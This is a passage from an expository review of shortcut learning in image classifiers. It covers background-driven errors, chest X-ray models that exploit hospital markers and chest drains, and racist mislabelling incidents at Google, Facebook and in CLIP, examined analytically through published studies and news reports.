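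The same version of CLIP lost 23.8 points of accuracy on average when only the background changed. The loss varied widely by class, from almost nothing for three classes to more than 50 points for three others. The researchers then tested 18 CLIP-type models.

| Range across the 18 models | New background | New background, object at a different size |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.9–65.2% | 22.1–39.3% |
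| Share of errors that were background-driven | 14.0–36.0% | 28.4–50.7% |
| Share of errors between similar classes | 33.6–54.8% | 7.7–33.1% |

On new backgrounds, 17 of the 18 models confused similar classes more often than they made background-driven errors. Larger models were more accurate but did not reliably depend less on backgrounds.

The distinction between the two kinds of error is useful, but the method may understate the role of backgrounds. It identifies the patches that supported the wrong answer but doesn't test whether the answer would have been right with the original background. Suppose a model labels a jaguar correctly in a forest but labels the same jaguar "cheetah" on a savanna, with the animal's coat as the strongest evidence both times. COVAR's method would count this as a confusion between similar classes, although the change of background caused it. On the other hand,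 the 23.8-point drop compares edited pictures with untouched ones, so it includes the effect of any damage the editing model did to the animals.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, avoid most of that second problem by comparing pasted pictures only with each other. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes and inserted other objects that were progressively less like the original. They measured the distance between two classes using the last layer of the classifiers themselves, which holds a list of numbers for each class. Two classes count as close if their lists, treated as vectors, point in a similar direction. They averaged these distances over ten networks.

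Accuracy fell in all 35 models tested, including CLIP, as the object and background grew less alike. It dropped by about 9 to 19 points between the closest pairs and the most distant. Measuring distance by the meanings of words or by a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts gave differently shaped curves. Scenes with people or human surroundings often reversed the effect, making an unlikely object easier to recognise than a likely one. The interference came mainly from natural scenery, where animals usually are.

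### Searching for associations nobody suspected

All these tests began with the suspicion that backgrounds matter. Parent and colleagues designed SPELUNKA to find associations without a suspect. It examines how an image-text model ranks pictures, in these steps:

1. The user picks a set of pictures and a search phrase.
2. One program writes a caption for every picture, and another extracts the things that each caption mentions.
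3. The image-text model ranks the pictures by how well they match the phrase.
4. For each thing e, the program subtracts its frequency in the whole set from its frequency among the top-ranked pictures: Δ(e) = p_top(e) − p_all(e).

A large positive value means the model tends to rank pictures containing e higher. As a check, the researchers turned half of a set of photographs of televisions grey and searched the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey. When they searched a collection of faces for "person" using one model, AIMv2, "smiling" was 12.3 percentage points more common among the top results than in the whole collection. Of the 15 associations they could check on a second collection of faces, 14 went in the same direction.

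The captions will contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that the measured difference can still be expected to have the right sign. If a captioning program mentions e in a fraction α of the pictures that contain it, and in a fraction β of those that don't, then the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true one, so its sign is right as long as α is greater than β. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked pictures as for the rest. This assumption could fail if the captioning program and the image-text model have learned the same associations from similar data.

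SPELUNKA provides less evidence about animals. On Waterbirds, it extracted words such as "water", "ocean" and "trees" from the captions, which shows that it can detect the scenery but not that a model associates the scenery with a kind of bird. The method measures which pictures rank first in a search, and an association in that ranking need not cause a wrong label.

### Objects that aren't there

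Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures in words, so a researcher can ask one directly whether an animal is present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* studies LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. One experiment measured how often the original model said an object was present in pictures that lacked the object but kept its usual surroundings.

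| Picture without the object | Wrongly reported as present, original model | After training against the cues (three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Object masked out | 61.2% | 12.3–21.4% |
| Object removed and the hole filled | 64.8% | 15.8–22.5% |
| Photograph with the cue but no object | 56.0% | 14.9–19.8% |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because a mask in the shape of a giraffe still shows which animal was there. The other two rows don't have this problem, and their rates are about as high. These models have only 7 to 9 billion adjustable values, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Unlike the earlier results, where a classifier could use both the animal and the scenery, as with a cow on a beach, these come from pictures with no animal in them. The surroundings alone were enough for the models to answer "yes" more than half the time.

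### People use context too

One could object that people also use context to identify animals. When biologists can't identify an animal in a dark or blurred camera-trap picture, they look through the neighbouring frames and follow the movement. Davenport and Potter (2004), in *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, showed people photographs for 80 milliseconds, each followed by a masking image. People named the main object more accurately when it belonged in the scene than when it didn't.

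So using the background can't by itself be a sign of a foreign concept. In fact, it is often the right thing to do. If the look of an animal and its surroundings are independent once we know the species, the odds that it is a cow rather than a camel are

(prior odds) × P(scene | cow)/P(scene | camel) × P(look | cow)/P(look | camel).

In the cow and camel collection, 5% of cows and 95% of camels are on sand, so sand divides the odds of "cow" by 19. If the animal is a distant blur that looks four times as likely to be a cow as a camel, the sand makes the odds almost five to one in favour of a camel, and "camel" is the sensible answer. But if the animal is in plain view and its shape favours a cow by a thousand to one, the odds are still more than fifty to one in favour of a cow. A classifier that answers "camel" in this second case gives sand more weight than even its unbalanced training photographs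 justify.

Some of the results above are partly sensible by this standard. The share of background-driven errors in COVAR rose when the objects changed size, and a small animal gives less evidence than a large one. Errors on ImageNet pictures with swapped backgrounds are harder to excuse because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs. They infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, though they didn't test any people on the altered pictures. Reporting an object that isn't in the picture is the hardest error to excuse, since a person with time to look would notice that it was missing.

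The network ViT-B/16 divides a picture into patches and combines what it has computed about each into a single answer. Bersch and colleagues found that in some of its mistakes, many patches pointed to the right object but the final answer was something else. A simple procedure that gave the patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points, and it corrected about nine such mistakes for every right answer it made wrong. The researchers measured this on the same pictures they used to develop the procedure, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. Most of the fall in accuracy came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the object at all, which became more common as the scenery became less fitting.

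## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

The machine, the technician and the software that produce a chest X-ray all leave traces in the image. These traces are harder to see than the grass behind a cow in a photograph, and even radiologists may not notice them. A classifier can use them to identify where the X-ray came from, and that location can predict the diagnosis.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

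For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia in the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, and kept the Indiana X-rays as an outside test.

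They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC of the network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.931 |
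| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Oddly, the network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs, gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and gives every NIH X-ray the same low one. Let a be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other X-rays that do. The program ranks a random pair correctly if the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties if both are from the same hospital. So

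AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b).

Given the hospitals' pneumonia rates and test set sizes, a is about 0.92 and b about 0.20, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and got 0.861. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the program's AUC is exactly 0.5, and it would not help a doctor decide which of that hospital's patients to treat.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left or right, but the network could also use other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Image processing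 or compression may have left identifying traces in these regions.

The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

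To test whether a pneumonia classifier would use such differences, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
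| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The strongest evidence in the study is that the network did better on pooled X-rays the more accurately the hospital predicted the diagnosis, and that this advantage disappeared in Indiana. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. The evidence that unbalanced training inflated the pooled score is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the network worse at a new hospital.

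The same caution applies to the original network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. Its score there was about as good as its score within Mount Sinai, and higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained on a single hospital scored there. Most of the fall occurred because the pooled score of 0.931 was inflated. The network had also learned something about lungs, because otherwise it would have scored 0.5 within each hospital.

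Its training labels were unreliable too. The NIH labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports for signs of disease using hand-written rules. Zech and colleagues labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays with a text classifier trained on about 400 reports that people had labelled, and it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, many of them too unstable to travel to the radiology department, but part of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from the labelling. The network could improve its score by learning which hospital's X-rays were more readily labelled as pneumonia. When a doctor and such a network disagree about "pneumonia", the cause may be a difference in thresholds rather than in concepts.

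### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

If all the X-rays of sick patients come from one source and all the other X-rays come from a second, a program that only recognises the source has a perfect AUC. Many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on data like this. Janizek, who helped investigate them, calls it "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

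In the October 2020 preprint *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee put together a dataset of the same kind, with 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. A second dataset seemed fairer because all its X-rays were from the Valencia region of Spain, though the positives and negatives came from separate collections made at different times.

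Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset. On the other dataset, their AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so they lost at least about half of their advantage over guessing. Different meanings of "COVID-19" in the two datasets don't seem to explain the drop. X-rays chosen for scientific papers probably show visible disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

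The researchers also edited X-rays to test particular cues. In one experiment, they swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% for the negative X-ray, and fell but stayed near 99% for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the negative X-ray's probability more than the markers did. In another negative X-ray, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays. This raised the probability from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%. In these individual examples, markers and positioning affected the network's output, but only the marker swap came close to changing an answer.

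The networks could probably detect real signs of disease too. When DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. But they conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from detecting the disease. About half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and some of the rest could have come from cues that the datasets shared. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex almost as well in one dataset as in the other. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a classifier could use sex as a cue and still do well on the other dataset. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such cues.

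DeGrave said in Imaging Technology News that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, perhaps only for research.

### The drain in a collapsed lung

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied an existing network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found a drain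 in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference, much as average accuracy can hide poor worst-group accuracy. Here the group with the worst performance is also the one that matters most to doctors, because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

The drain differs from snow or a hospital's marker because the disease helps to cause it. A doctor diagnoses a collapsed lung and then inserts a drain, so a drain is good evidence of a collapsed lung at almost any hospital. But the drain appears only after somebody has found the disease. As Zech and colleagues had already warned, a classifier that looks for drains could clear an untreated patient in the emergency department because they have no drain yet. Testing the classifier at another hospital could miss this problem,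 and training it to use only cues that work equally well at every hospital would not necessarily fix it.

Labels taken from reports make this harder to avoid. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that some NIH X-rays have positive labels even though they were taken after treatment. In such an X-ray, a chest drain may be clearer evidence for the label than anything in the lung.

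Doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove by itself that the network used drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence. Its classifiers performed differently on men and women, who also differed in how often they had drains. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both groups, the difference in performance was no longer significant.

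### Do newer models still use these cues?

Many newer systems start from large models pre-trained on X-rays and reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six image-text models on X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without chest drains. Five did better when there was a drain, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that adjusts for how rare the disease is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another collection, so its score had little room to fall when there was no drain.

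Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of MedCLIP, one of the five. They found a much smaller difference, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence that the drain no longer mattered. Their drain group included X-rays both with and without a collapsed lung, so a program that detected only drains would have scored 0.5 in each group and shown no gap. Software had also assigned the drain labels for the healthy lungs, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

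A model can also use one disease as a cue for another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal X-rays, then ran four existing models on the results. Every model changed its scores for diseases the researchers had not added. With Ark+, a large pre-trained model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when prompted for something else. Training a new model on both real and edited X-rays reduced the problem and improved AUC at outside hospitals for five of six diseases.

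The clearest evidence that drains still matter comes from removing their influence. In Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a doctor who suspected that classifiers relied on the drain asked a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, for a collapsed-lung classifier that did not. The agent trained a separate drain detector, balanced the training X-rays by disease and drain, and trained the network to discard information about drains.

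| | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms on X-rays with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| AUC without drains, VinDr-CXR (Hanoi) | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUC without drains, Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

If drains had no effect, about 16% of false alarms would have been on X-rays with a drain. The corrected classifier also depended on drains less than two large pre-trained medical models did, including CLEAR, which is known for resisting such cues. The correction worked because a doctor knew what to look for. Nobody could have given the same instruction about the traces in Zech's X-rays before discovering them. The classifier still detects only 55% of collapsed lungs in patients who already have a drain, and the agent's instructions for doctors include a warning that it has not been validated for these patients.

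### Testing at outside hospitals now

Recent systems vary in how well their performance carries over to new data. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), written by the developers of a chest X-ray system built in Thailand, reports an average AUC of 0.994 on data like the system's training data and 0.970 across 13 Thai hospitals. This small drop shows that good performance can carry over, at least within one country. But *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) found that a model trained at one site did far worse on outside recordings, even when they came from the same general type of ultrasound probe.

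A classifier can have a good AUC at a new hospital and still fail seriously when it gives yes-or-no answers. Those answers depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as positive, and the AUC doesn't measure whether that cut-off is in the right place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. For DenseNet-121, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

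The cut-offs chosen at NIH transferred much less well. DenseNet-121 used them to detect 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (about one case out of 121), although its AUC for the condition was still above 0.82. The other network detected none at Stanford. The share of cases detected rose for some other diseases. Chapagai and colleagues did not trace these changes to particular cues, and differences in patients or machines could shift the scores even if the networks did not rely on a spurious feature. Heat maps of the networks' decisions did not reliably identify the mistakes. A hospital would have to check the cut-off for each disease against its own patients before using the networks' answers.

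## People labelled as gorillas and primates

In 2015, Google Photos put pictures of two Black people in a group called "Gorillas". In 2021, Facebook asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted more videos about primates. Rane and colleagues cite the Facebook case as an example of a machine with a different concept. The X-ray researchers could retrain their networks and edit the images to find out which cues mattered, but only Google and Facebook could run such tests on these systems. Neither company seems to have published a full technical account of its error, so the evidence about causes comes from short public remarks, former employees and tests of other systems.

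### The "Gorillas" folder

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It grouped users' pictures by what they showed and named each group. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures. In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), he recalls that the app recognised his brother's graduation but labelled a series of photographs of him and a friend at a concert as gorillas. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, the other groups in the screenshot, such as "skyscrapers" and "bikes", seemed to be correct.

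CBS News describes the pictures as selfies of Alciné and his friend, whereas Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, describes more than 80 photographs that Alciné had taken of the friend. Eighty mistakes are probably not much stronger evidence than one, because pictures of the same person at the same concert are very alike, and whatever misled the classifier in one would probably mislead it in most of the others. Google has not published how many pictures of Black people the app labelled correctly, so the error rate is unknown and could have been tiny. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, who later co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, points out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion mistake will come to light.

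About two hours after Alciné's post, Yonatan Zunger, who was in charge of Google's social products, asked him for permission to examine his account data. Google dealt with the immediate problem within 14 hours. A spokesperson said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry that this happened". In the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger says Google was also working on longer-term fixes, both in choosing which words to be careful about in photographs of people and in recognising dark-skinned faces better. Alciné told the BBC he still wanted to know what images and people Google had used to train the system.

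### The Facebook prompt

The Facebook video, dated June 2020, came from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. It showed Black men in altercations with white civilians and police officers and had nothing to do with monkeys or apes. More than a year later, Facebook automatically asked viewers if they would like to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The New York Times' *Facebook Apologizes After A.I. Puts 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* (2021) reports that Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, received a screenshot of the prompt from a friend and posted it in a feedback forum for current and former staff.

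Facebook apologised for "an unacceptable error". In a longer statement quoted by TheBlaze, it said it had disabled the entire topic recommendation feature to investigate the cause. A product manager had also promised to look for the root cause, but the reports don't give one or show whether other videos received similar prompts.

The Facebook case is weaker evidence about a classifier than the Google case. Google Photos grouped private pictures by what was in them, so its classifier must have worked mostly from the images. Facebook's prompt was a recommendation based on a topic attached to the video, and the software could have taken that topic from the frames, the title, the comments or the habits of the people who watched it. If users had posted racist comments under the video, for example, a program that processed only text could have produced "primates" without analysing the images of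 the men. There is no evidence that this happened, but no published finding rules it out.

### What could have caused Google's error

The most specific explanation comes from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. In 2023, eight years after the event, they told The New York Times that the company had not put enough photographs of Black people in the training data. The newspaper did not name them. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, a retelling of the Times article, attributes this explanation to Google itself, which makes it sound like an official finding.

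In a 2017 essay, however, Zunger wrote that the training data included a wide range of people of all races. The two accounts, neither of which includes figures, are compatible because a collection can include every group and still contain very few examples of some.

Having too few photographs of Black people in the training data could produce this error. Gorillas are dark, so darkness helps to separate them from most of the people in a collection where nearly everyone has light skin. A network that used darkness as a cue for "gorilla" would reduce its average training error, and the few dark-skinned people it got wrong would add little to the total, much like the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. With more photographs of Black people, the same cue would cause many more mistakes in training, and reducing the error would require a better cue. This is only a hypothesis about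 Google's network, but other commercial systems of the period did make more errors on people with darker skin. Metz describes tests in which Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had face-analysis services identify people's sex. The services were wrong about 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's service was wrong about 21% of the time and IBM's about 35%.

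Another possible cause is the image itself. Cameras and image-processing software often preserve less detail in dark skin, especially in poor light. In 2015, Zunger said that earlier trouble with faces came partly from inadequate handling of skin tones and lighting. If this was the main cause, the mistakes should have been concentrated in dim pictures, and brightening a picture should often have corrected its label. Adding more photographs of Black people to the training set would have helped less than under the previous explanation, because the picture being classified would have lacked some of the information the classifier needed.

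Zunger put more weight on a third factor, the software's lack of historical context. According to Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* (2019), which quotes his essay, he said that the software had also mistaken white people for animals such as dogs and seals. In his view, the gorilla error was so harmful because "nobody thought to explain to it the long history" of racists comparing Black people to apes. Ordinary training does not increase the penalty for a wrong label when the label is an insult, so calling a Black man a gorilla carries the same penalty as calling a toddler a seal.

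Zunger had already made the claim about dogs and seals two years earlier. A 2015 press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a tweet in which he said that Google Photos had confused white faces with these animals "until recently". The report also says that Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had labelled both Black and white people "animals" and "apes" that May. So image classifiers of the time did sometimes mistake white people for animals. But Zunger was responsible for the product, and he gave no rates. The confusion of white people with seals could have been rare even if the confusion of Black people with gorillas was common.

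The former employees also said that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before releasing it. This can't explain why the classifier made the mistake, but it helps explain why Alciné found it rather than someone at Google. Some years later, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest security camera made a similar mistake during internal testing, when it mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed the problem before customers could use the feature.

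Metz also describes a racial error with a much clearer cause. In 2017, Clarifai, whose labelling service Beery and colleagues had tried on their photographs of cows, was building a program to detect pornography. Its engineers trained the program to block images from pornographic websites and allow stock photographs. Most of the people in the stock photographs were white, while those in the pornography were more racially mixed. Deborah Raji, who worked there, realised that the program was learning to classify images of Black people as pornographic. Skin colour was a spurious feature that predicted the label in the training data, just as grass predicts "cow". Collecting more images from the same two sources would not have removed this correlation. The explanation offered for Google's error is that the training data had too few examples of a group, whereas in Clarifai's data the group appeared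 much more often under one label than the other.

### Removing the label

Google's lasting remedy was to stop Photos from using the word "gorilla". In 2018, WIRED magazine tested the app with 40,000 images of animals. New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reports that the app found pandas and poodles easily but gave no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking several of these terms. The app still found baboons, gibbons and marmosets, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

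Google's technology could still identify gorillas despite the block. MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) points out that Cloud Vision, a labelling service Google sells to other businesses, labelled them correctly.

In 2023, The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images in four companies' services.

| Service | Search for gorillas | Other searches |
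|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most animals, including lemurs, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape | Found particular animals, but not most primates |
| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Also returned too many kinds of animal |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing for any animal tried |

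Forty-four images are too few to measure accuracy, but they are enough to detect a complete block. The results for Google and Apple look deliberate because both services recognised other animals well and failed on almost exactly the animals that people use as racial insults. Microsoft's empty results seem to come from a weak search function. Google confirmed its block, saying that the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", while Apple declined to comment. Google Photos had found baboons in 2018 but did not in 2023, so Google may have widened its block.

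The newspaper also tried Google Lens, which searches the web using a picture. Lens suggested a breed for a dog but gave no name for a gorilla. It did return other photographs of gorillas as similar images, so Google had removed only the name and not the software's ability to group gorillas together.

Google's reasoning can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that a picture shows a gorilla and not a person, c the cost of calling a person a gorilla, and m the cost of leaving a gorilla without a label. Using the label has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and withholding it has an expected cost of pm. The app should therefore use the label only if

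p > c / (c + m).

The threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad, and 0.999 if the insult is 999 times as bad. A complete block amounts to a threshold that no picture can reach. Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label "at least for a while", arguing that few people need to find gorillas in their photographs.

A very high threshold would let the app find some gorillas, but would be safe only if the probabilities were reliable for dark-skinned people. A network trained on few images of them might assign a probability of 0.9999 to a wrong label. Google could have measured how often this happened. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple could by then tell people from other primates but did not want to risk their reputations. While the block is in place,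 users cannot check whether the companies can do this.

Changing the penalties for mistakes by hand works only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. A classifier with 1,000 labels can confuse one label with another in 999,000 ways. WNYC mentions that Flickr had labelled pictures of concentration camps "jungle gyms", a dangerous confusion that few engineers would have listed in advance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, told WNYC that people would have to tell the machine why it makes specific mistakes, and that it would need thousands or millions of examples to catch all the types of error.

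The 2018 and 2023 tests apply to the older search in Google Photos. Google has since introduced Ask Photos, a search based on its Gemini models. After complaints about Ask Photos, Google announced a switch that would let users return to the older search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The two searches may treat gorillas differently. A system that can interpret a whole question might not need a fixed list of forbidden words, but it could have its own block. Anyone repeating the 2023 test would have to test both searches.

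### Changing only the skin colour

Outsiders can test a company's classifier by giving it two versions of a picture that differ in one respect. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, did this with Google's Cloud Vision in April 2020. Its article *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which the service labelled "gun". When the testers covered the skin with a salmon-coloured overlay, the label changed to "monocular". Both labels were wrong, but "gun" could lead a security guard to treat a person as armed.

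Google apologised and changed the confidence scores for its firearm labels, and the "gun" label disappeared from the picture. This was a milder form of the remedy it had used for gorillas. The company said it had found no evidence of systemic bias, and that objects had been wrongly labelled as firearms in images of people with a range of skin tones. Agathe Balayn, a researcher of bias in automated systems at Delft University of Technology, tried several other images and concluded that the labelling might be inaccurate without being statistically biased.

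The overlay shows that colour affected the label for that photograph, but not that darker skin makes "gun" more likely in general. Almost any change can alter the label of an object that a classifier barely recognises, and a salmon patch on the wall behind the hand might also have changed the label. A better test would apply light and dark overlays to hundreds of photographs and compare how many harmless labels became "gun" with each. If the two numbers were about equal, the classifier would be unreliable but not biased.

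In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril came a little closer to such a test. An iPhone had put a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters under "Animal", but it labelled a version with lighter skin only as "People". Google's service added the label "Mammals" only to the darker version. Kayser-Bril then tried other cartoon characters, and in most cases a dark overlay on the skin made Google's service label the character as an animal. A repeated effect in the same direction is better evidence than the single thermometer example, although the article doesn't report how many characters the testers tried.

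It is less clear how much cartoons reveal about photographs. Many cartoon animals stand upright and wear clothes, so colour may be one of the few cues that separate them from cartoon people. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's also reported that her phone had labelled her children "Animal". He lists several possible causes, including unbalanced training data and racist labelling of that data, and concludes that nobody can identify the precise cause without an independent audit.

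### Giving CLIP a list of labels

Researchers can examine image-text models such as CLIP much more closely, because anyone can download a version and offer it any labels. When OpenAI's researchers introduced CLIP in 2021, they tested it on photographs of faces, offering it labels for animals and criminals alongside labels for people. Black people received the animal labels more often than any other group. When the researchers added the label "child", the model gave far fewer young people an animal or crime label.

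The effect of one extra label follows from how CLIP chooses. It converts the picture and each label into lists of numbers and calculates s, a measure of how well they match. It then turns the matches into probabilities:

P(label k) = exp(τ·s_k) / Σ exp(τ·s_j),

where the sum runs over all the labels on offer and τ is a constant of about 100. Because τ is so large, a difference of 0.01 in the match multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The next table works through a hypothetical photograph of a boy.

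| Label | Match | Probability with two labels | Probability with "child" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| human being | 0.22 | 27% | 4% |
| criminal | 0.23 | 73% | 11% |
| child | 0.25 | not offered | 84% |

Adding the label "child" gives the boy a correct description, but "criminal" still matches his picture better than "human being" does, by exactly as much as before. If a later user leaves "child" off the list, the model labels him "criminal" again. An error rate from such a test therefore depends on both the model and the list of labels.

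*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) used a similar test to see whether more training data helps. The researchers gave models eight labels, including "human being" and "criminal", for 597 faces from the Chicago Face Database, a collection of standardised portraits. They compared a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web with one trained on 2.32 billion. The larger collection raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, but it also halved the average probability of "human being". The average probability of "criminal" nearly tripled for Black men, from 0.22 to 0.65, and doubled for Black women. The paper's summary gives a fivefold increase for Black men, perhaps on a different measure.

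This result counts against the idea that more data alone will fix such errors. A collection nearly six times as large probably contains far more pictures of Black people, but it also contains more captions that link them with crime, and the model learns from both. The larger collection may also have had a different mixture of pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The choice of labels matters too, because people rarely caption a portrait "human being", and a plain portrait of someone facing the camera looks a little like a police photograph. That could raise the score for "criminal" for everybody, but it would not explain why the shift was especially large for Black faces.

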